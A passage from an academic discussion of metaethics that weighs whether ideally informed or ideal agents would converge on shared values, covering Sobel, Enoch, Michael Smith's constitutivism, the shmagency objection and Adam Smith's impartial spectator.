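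Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so it would be a strange choice for someone who wanted to rig the results. He also rejects Enoch's suggestion that idealisation might make a person's good alien to her. He points out that visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and do not worry that the preferences they form with this information are not really their own.

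Enoch opens his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing again that response-dependent theorists rarely let all our actual responses count.

Sobel's reply is a good defence of requiring information and vivid imagination, but it does not support most of the other conditions that might produce agreement. A Ridge man who knows exactly what a feud would be like may still hate the man who insulted him, and his hatred need not give him a false picture of anything. So Sobel's argument does not justify requiring dispassion unless the hatred distorts what he imagines. It also does not justify requiring him to be impartial or benevolent, or to prefer simple principles. Yet the Ridge and the Valley still disagree, even though they already have all the information and imagination they could want.

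This is a serious problem for someone who wants to defend idealisation in Sobel's way and also avoid relativism. It is not a problem for Sobel himself, because he is discussing what is good for a particular person, and nobody expects that to be the same for everyone.

### Revising the concept

Enoch accepts that his challenge does not defeat theorists who want to revise our ideas about value. They can agree that people ordinarily think of values as independent of us, deny that such values exist, and offer a response-dependent notion as the best replacement. Marko Jurjako takes this approach to reasons in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024). He argues that the revised notion avoids the problems of realism and still allows some of our judgements about reasons to be true.

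Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, is sympathetic to Jurjako's project but thinks the revision needs more justification. On Sun's account, we have the concept of a moral reason because some things seem to matter regardless of what anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, it is unclear why we should change the concept's meaning rather than drop the concept. Someone who asks whether cruelty would be wrong even if nobody minded it is not asking what people would mind under certain conditions.

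Revision may also be unnecessary, since many people say in surveys that both parties to a moral dispute can be correct. Sun doubts that we can learn much from these answers. Respondents may mean only that an act can be permissible in one situation and not in another, which any realist would accept. They are also more likely to say that someone must be mistaken when the act is very bad, such as selling children, although an act's badness has no obvious bearing on whether morality depends on our attitudes.

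Jurjako understands a reason as a fact on which an agent would be disposed to act when rational. Sun points out that "rational" may name a normative property that we cannot reduce to psychology. If so, that property raises some of the difficulties that made Jurjako reject realism.

Revision offers one way to get agreement honestly. Suppose the Ridge and the Valley want to trade with each other and keep the peace. They might decide to use "good" from now on for whatever calm and impartial people would approve of, as we let people with ordinary eyesight set the standard for "red". They would be choosing the conditions for a shared purpose, without having to pretend they had discovered anything. But a Ridge woman who cared more about honour than trade could reasonably refuse to join in, and the new definition would give her no reason to change her mind.

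### When agreement would be a result

Suppose a Ridge philosopher and a Valley philosopher try to list the conditions for good reflection before they know what conclusions those conditions will lead to. They could both accept "knows how many people die in feuds" and "does not contradict herself", because they can check both without first agreeing about retaliation. They could not use "takes insults as seriously as they deserve", because they disagree about how seriously that is. Agreement can be a result of reflection only if the conditions leave out the values in dispute, so that people on both sides can tell who meets the conditions.

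Each condition also needs a justification that would hold even if the condition drove people apart. Freivogel's simulated agents, for example, agreed more often when they gave more weight to having a simple and powerful theory. This is evidence that better reflection brings people together if we have independent grounds for wanting simple theories in ethics, but not if we chose the weights because they increase agreement.

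Finally, the claim of convergence must be open to challenge. Smith believes that convergence is necessary, and a necessary truth cannot turn out false, but an argument for one can contain a mistake. A critic must be able to describe an agent who seems to meet all the conditions but does not value kindness, and a defender must then find something wrong with that agent besides his indifference to kindness. If the defender only insists that the agent must have gone wrong somewhere, no example could count against convergence.

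Street's remark about the man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is a good model. She finds a conflict between his own plans that he can recognise as a problem for himself, without first assuming that pain on a Tuesday is bad. To exclude the Ridge woman in the same way, a theorist would have to find a conflict within her own plans and judgements, and describe it without saying that retaliation is wrong.

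## Deriving shared values from the nature of agency

The Ridge woman's plans and judgements about insults may contain no such conflict. But she is also an agent, someone who forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what she wants. Constitutivists think that some standards for action follow from what it is to act or to be an agent. If they are right, these standards apply to every possible agent, and ideal agents might share some values because they are all agents, not because a theorist picked them for their values.

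A defender of necessary convergence needs to explain why all possible agents would end up with the same desires. *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires* (Dalsotto, 2018) quotes a comparison of Enoch's. If you asked people to pick a number between 0 and 1 and they all picked the same one, you would be amazed. You might explain it by their liking for symmetry, if the number was 0.5, or by something in the human brain. But neither explanation would work if every *possible* person picked that number, including people with quite different brains. Enoch finds convergence in the desires of all possible agents just as incredible, unless something explains it. Michael Smith explains it by the fact that they are all agents.

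### Smith's argument

Smith gave up his circular 1994 defence of convergence, and his 2024 argument starts from the idea of an agent instead. He counts anything as an agent if its behaviour is complex enough to need explaining by beliefs and desires, so magpies and sharks are agents too. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea of a "goodness-fixing kind", a kind of thing that comes with its own standard for ranking its members. A parasite feeds on a host at the host's expense, so a good parasite is one that does this well, however bad it is for everyone else. Smith thinks that agents have a standard of this sort too, and that concern for others follows from it:

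1. Agents form beliefs and act on them to satisfy their desires, so we can rank agents by how well they do this. Those at the top also respond well to normative reasons, which sharks cannot understand.
2. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and does it robustly. She would still do it if she or her circumstances were somewhat different.
3. On the Humean view, she can have any intrinsic desires that fit together coherently. We should at least add self-control, which makes her more robust. If she lost her resolve, she might pinch herself and so recover it.
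4. She is still vulnerable to her earlier self. At twenty she may not care about the plans she will have at fifty, and may ruin the health she will need for them.
5. She is also vulnerable to other people. A Humean can suppose that their desires happen to suit hers, that she is strong enough to dominate them, or that they cannot reach her. But if things had been slightly different, they could have stopped her.
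6. She would be more secure if ideal agents, simply because they are ideal, had two further intrinsic desires. One is that everyone be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities, unless that use would itself interfere with someone. Everyone else in her world must be ideal too. If one of these desires lapsed, its owner would still recognise a reason to help or to hold back, and could use self-control to act on it.
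7. This account needs nothing beyond the natural world, so it is as simple as the Humean one, and its ideal agents are more robust. It is therefore the better account.
8. So all possible ideal agents have both desires. Since our reasons depend on what our ideal selves would want us to do, everyone has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever they actually want.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) argues that Humeans contradict themselves. They say that an ideal agent can have any intrinsic desires, but they also think of her as exercising her abilities robustly, which Smith thinks requires particular desires. A Humean could escape the contradiction by denying that an ideal agent must be robust in this sense, so Smith's objection depends on why robustness matters.

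### What ideal agents would agree about

Ideal agents would then necessarily converge, but on far less than Smith hoped for in 1994. One might spend her life on mathematics and another on surfing. The only desires they would have to share are the desires to help and not to interfere, which Smith now treats as the source of all moral reasons.

Even this much would settle some disputes. Infants and many animals are agents in Smith's sense, so we would have reason to help them and not interfere with them. Two ideal observers could then not disagree completely about the captured birds in Brandt's study of the Hopi, because both would see a reason not to tie a bird to a string.

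Insults are a harder case. A blow that breaks a man's jaw interferes with much of what he wants to do, and ideal people from the Ridge and the Valley would both count this against it. But the ideal Ridge woman could also value honour, and Smith thinks that people have reason to do whatever they want, as well as reason to help and not to interfere. When these reasons conflict, the best option is the one that comes closest to balancing them as they are balanced in a world of ideal agents. He admits that this is vague. What counts as interference is also vague. Extreme agony can stop a person from acting at all and the faintest pain cannot, but there is no exact point between them at which causing pain becomes interference. Because of this vagueness, the two communities might still disagree about a slap.

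Smith suggests two ways to make the reasons more definite. People can agree on social rules, or philosophers can return to the search for reflective equilibrium, this time starting from the conclusions about agency and admitting other moral judgements only if they reflect Enlightenment values such as freedom, equality, dignity and self-control. That would exclude the man who is confident that we must sometimes kill at random. The restriction is fair if the argument from agency succeeds, but otherwise it just excludes people for their values. Even if it is fair, it may not exclude the Ridge, because although honour is not on Smith's list, a Ridge philosopher could say that people answer insults to defend their dignity.

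Ideal agents might also disagree about how to weigh helping against not interfering. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, considers someone who wants to take a drug that will damage his ability to think. Stopping him would interfere with him now, but letting him go ahead would fail to protect the abilities he will need later. Davis mentions Jessica Flanigan's point that roller coasters, sleeping aids and falling in love can incapacitate people, though nobody thinks this justifies stopping them. He defends a presumption against interfering in such cases, and also the stronger claim that we are always required not to interfere but only sometimes required to help. Part of his argument is that conflicting obligations would make an ideal agent less coherent, since she would intend to do things she could not do together.

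Smith does not accept the stronger claim. He thinks the reason to help sometimes outweighs the reason not to interfere, as it may when someone can save five people by sacrificing one. So two philosophers can accept much the same argument from agency and still disagree about such a case.

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, objects that the resulting morality differs too much from the one we have. A cruel remark, for example, may leave its victim able to think and act. Smith could reply that the remark interferes with her desire for respect. But if frustrating a desire counts as interference, so does opening a bakery next to someone else's.

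### Whether an ideal agent must care about everyone

Suppose a world contains only a queen and her gardener, and each is safe from the other only if the other wants to help and not to interfere.

| Who has the two desires | Is the queen safe from the gardener? | Is the gardener safe from the queen? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Only the gardener | Yes | No |
| Only the queen | No | Yes |
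| Neither | No | No |

The queen is just as safe when only the gardener has the desires as when they both do, because her own desires protect him, not her. So her need for security explains why she would want him to have the desires, but not why she must have them herself.

Smith closes this gap by requiring everyone in an ideal agent's world to be ideal. The gardener is not ideal while he is at the queen's mercy, so for him to be ideal, she must have the desires too. Smith's reason is that the queen's safety should not depend on what the gardener happens to want. If he wants to leave her alone only by chance, he might easily have wanted something else, whereas if he wants it because he is ideal, he would hold back even if the desire lapsed. Smith gives a similar answer to a queen who relies on domination. In a slightly different world, her guards would be weaker and the gardener could get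 past them.

This works against cases that depend on luck, but goodwill and power need not depend on luck. The queen's ancestors might have bred gardeners for devotion until only a miracle could make one disloyal. Or she might have armour that nobody could pierce in any world much like her own. To rule out these cases, Smith would have to show that a community of ideal agents is always more reliable than the best armour. That looks more like an engineering question than one we can answer by thinking about what an agent is.

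In earlier papers, Smith compared other people with one's own future self. Suppose, in an example Dalsotto takes from Bukoski, that you will have a terrible headache tomorrow and could prevent it by taking a pill, but you dislike pills. Refusing the pill would undermine your later ability to think and act. Smith said that what you do now also affects other people's abilities, and that it would be arbitrary to care about your future self and not about them. Bukoski objects that your future self is you and other people are not. Unless Smith can explain why this difference does not matter, he has assumed the impartiality he wanted to prove.

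Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, thinks Smith doesn't need the comparison, because agents depend on one another. The queen might neglect the gardener and later need food that he is too ill to grow. If she knew this would happen, she could look after him merely as a means to her own ends. But even an ideal agent does not know the future, and she could in principle come to need anyone. Her best protection is therefore a desire to help everyone. Davis similarly suggests that agents who care about everybody would keep their abilities more securely than agents who care only about people nearby.

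In principle, anyone might also come to threaten her. If she nurses the gardener back to health, he may use his strength to overthrow her. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that Smith must explain why helping someone who later hinders you does not count as undermining yourself. Without an explanation, uncertainty about the future gives the queen as much reason to weaken strangers as to help them. A wise ruler might decide between the two by the evidence about each stranger, as a Humean would recommend.

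### Whether robustness assumes agreement

Smith says we can test accounts of reasons by their robustness without begging questions about what reasons people have. He is right in one way, because Ridge and Valley philosophers could agree on what "robust" means without agreeing about retaliation, but they could not agree on a requirement to be benevolent without first discussing which values matter.

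But Bukoski points out that robustness is not a virtue in everything, since a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman replies that even a missile must keep its ability to find the target until it gets there. Agents differ from missiles because their work is never finished. Telling a joke ends with the punch line, but spending time with friends, caring for one's family and keeping healthy have no point at which they are complete, and she thinks that most of what we want for its own sake is like this. So agents need to keep their abilities for as long as they exist.

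This explains well why agents should usually look after their own abilities, but not why we should count favourable surroundings as part of being a good agent. Tennis players also have a standard of their own. A player would win more reliably if her opponents wanted her to win, but we think an ideal player is one who plays well enough to beat people who are trying to beat her. Smith could answer that tennis is a contest by definition and agency is not. Still, many agents want things that others want to prevent, and a Humean may think that coping with opposition is part of being a good agent.

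Robustness might also favour quite different values. A Stoic, for example, might want only to judge clearly and to accept whatever happens. Other people can take her property or lock her up without frustrating her desires, so she needs much less from them than Smith's ideal agents need from each other. Smith could object that she has avoided the problem by wanting so little, since he thinks an ideal agent must be able to satisfy desires of any kind.

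However, Smith's own ideal agents cannot satisfy every kind of desire either. Street's coherent Caligula would live safely in a world of ideal agents, but his ideal self would not let him torture anyone. Such a world protects his abilities but prevents him from using them as he most wants to. It is clearly better for his victims, but it is better for Caligula, as an agent, only if his safety matters more than getting what he wants most. Smith can avoid that comparison by judging an account by how well all its ideal agents can succeed together, but that standard already favors accounts on which they get along. He also concedes that he has compared his account only with the Humean's and has not shown that his is the best.

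### Korsgaard's route

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from what a person must value to act at all. For her, an agent is someone who makes herself into a unified person by acting on principles she endorses, instead of following whichever impulse is strongest. To treat anything as a reason, an agent must think that her endorsement matters, and so must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose what to pursue. Korsgaard argues that the agent must then value the humanity of others too, because reasons are essentially public. She compares this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there cannot be a language only one person could understand. If she is right, Caligula commits himself to valuing his victims merely by treating his own pleasure as a reason. But as Ben-Moshe (2023) reports, critics say that the comparison shows only that reasons are not essentially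 private. Caligula's victims may understand why he wants to torture them, and he may understand why they want to escape, without any of them sharing the others' reasons. Korsgaard's argument does not rely on the dangers that other people pose, so a queen in impenetrable armour is no special problem for it, but it is just as hard for Korsgaard to get from valuing oneself to valuing others.

### The shmagent

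Enoch's best-known objection to constitutivism is that someone might not care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that Korsgaard says all agents must have. If she tells the shmagent that he is not really acting, he can let her classify him as she likes and reply, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent" (quoted in Ferrero 2009). Similarly, people who move chess pieces around to make pretty patterns are not playing chess, but this gives them no reason to try to checkmate each other.

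Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable in a way that chess is not. You can stop playing chess, but if you deliberate about whether to be an agent, you are already exercising your agency. People can escape agency, for example by falling into a coma. *The Shmagency Question* accepts this but argues that there is no standpoint outside agency from which they could intelligibly ask what they have reason to do.

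In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) allows that the shmagent's question may make sense but denies that constitutivists have to answer it. Agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, just as parents have reason to feed their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents.

Enoch returned to the objection in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) and compared it with scepticism about knowledge. A sceptic who argues that no argument is any good undermines himself, but that does not show that our arguments are good. Likewise, if only an agent can ask the shmagent's question, it may follow only that we are stuck with certain standards, not that they deserve our respect.

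The problem is more ordinary in Smith's version, because the Ridge woman can ignore his standard without ceasing to be an agent. She can be an agent who is far from ideal, as magpies and sharks are. Perhaps anyone who asks questions about reasons must have beliefs and desires, but plenty of people don't want to help everyone. The inescapability of agency shows at most that Smith's ranking applies to her, just as the ranking of parasites applies to every tapeworm, and she may still ask why she should want to be near the top.

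Enoch puts this question to Smith in *Constitutivism on Rabbits Hats and Holy Grails*. Smith can answer that our reasons simply are what our ideal selves would want us to do. Enoch thinks anyone who finds the question compelling should not be satisfied with "because this is what 'reason' means". Lindeman replies that Smith only has to explain why there are reasons that apply to everyone, and does not have to make anyone care about the function of agency.

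Lindeman's reply answers relativism if Smith's account of ideal agents is correct and those agents determine our reasons. "The daleks have a reason not to exterminate people" would then be true whoever said it, even if it persuaded no dalek. But Bukoski doubts that Smith can connect ideal agents with reasons. In his earlier work, Smith tied our reasons to the desires of a fully rational adviser. In the argument from agency, an ideal agent is an excellent member of the kind "agent". The two might differ, just as an excellent burglar might give bad advice about how to live.

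Lindeman tries to show that ideal advisers would share the crucial desires. An adviser who might damage her own ability to form true beliefs would give good advice only by luck, so she needs whatever desires protect that ability, just as she needs the relevant information. This argument is persuasive for a desire not to deceive oneself, but less so for a desire to help every stranger, because an adviser whose judgement is already secure could give excellent advice without caring about strangers.

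### Building an ideal observer from ordinary life

Other philosophers take a less ambitious approach, deriving ideal conditions from the way people live together rather than from the nature of every possible agent. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe develops Adam Smith's idea of the "impartial spectator". Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's ideal observer is too godlike for us to know or care what he would approve of.

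On Adam Smith's account, people first learn to see themselves as those who judge them do. They come to want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Then they notice that actual bystanders are often misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake. People develop the idea of this spectator while trying to correct faults they already recognise in one another, so nobody has to choose his traits to produce the right answers.

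A spectator formed on the Ridge might still approve of retaliation. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage. The first spectator applies his society's standards fairly, but may share its view of who counts. A slave owner's spectator, for example, might be perfectly impartial between slave owners. The second is a universal spectator, who also considers the people whom the society ignores and gives no one's interests or perspective special weight. This spectator would forbid slavery and genocide everywhere but leave room for local customs. Adam Smith thought that a degree of politeness admired in Russia would seem barbaric at the French court, and that each nation's manners generally suit its situation.

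This explains how people could come to criticise their own society by extending something they already do. But a slave owner may say that he has good reason to stop at the first stage, and to get him past it Ben-Moshe needs the claim that stopping there is arbitrary. The universal spectator also may not settle the dispute about insults. He would consider both the shame of the man who was insulted and the pain of the man who was struck, and he might treat the response to an insult either as a matter of local manners or as a wrong that no custom can excuse.

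The process depends on people wanting to deserve one another's approval. Most humans probably want this, so the account may help explain why they would agree about slavery. A dalek that did not care whether it deserved anyone's praise would have no reason to imagine the spectator.
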